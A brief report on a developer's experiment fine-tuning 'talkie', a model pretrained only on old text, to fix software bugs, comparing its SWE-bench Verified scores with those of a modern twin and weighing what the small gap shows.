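Talkie was pretrained on old text, but it could still be taught to program. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm describes fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of AI systems working on software problems. Talkie then solved an average of 4.48% of 446 tasks on a version of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real programs. Its modern twin solved 5.75% after the same fine-tuning. That is about six more tasks, while talkie's results ranged from 16 to 23 tasks over five runs.

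Having code in its pretraining data gave the twin at most a small advantage once both models had trained on the same examples. Both scores are so low that the test may not reveal a real difference in skill, and fine-tuning on 100,000 examples is very different from learning from small fragments of data. But a model can evidently still learn a subject that was excluded from its pretraining.
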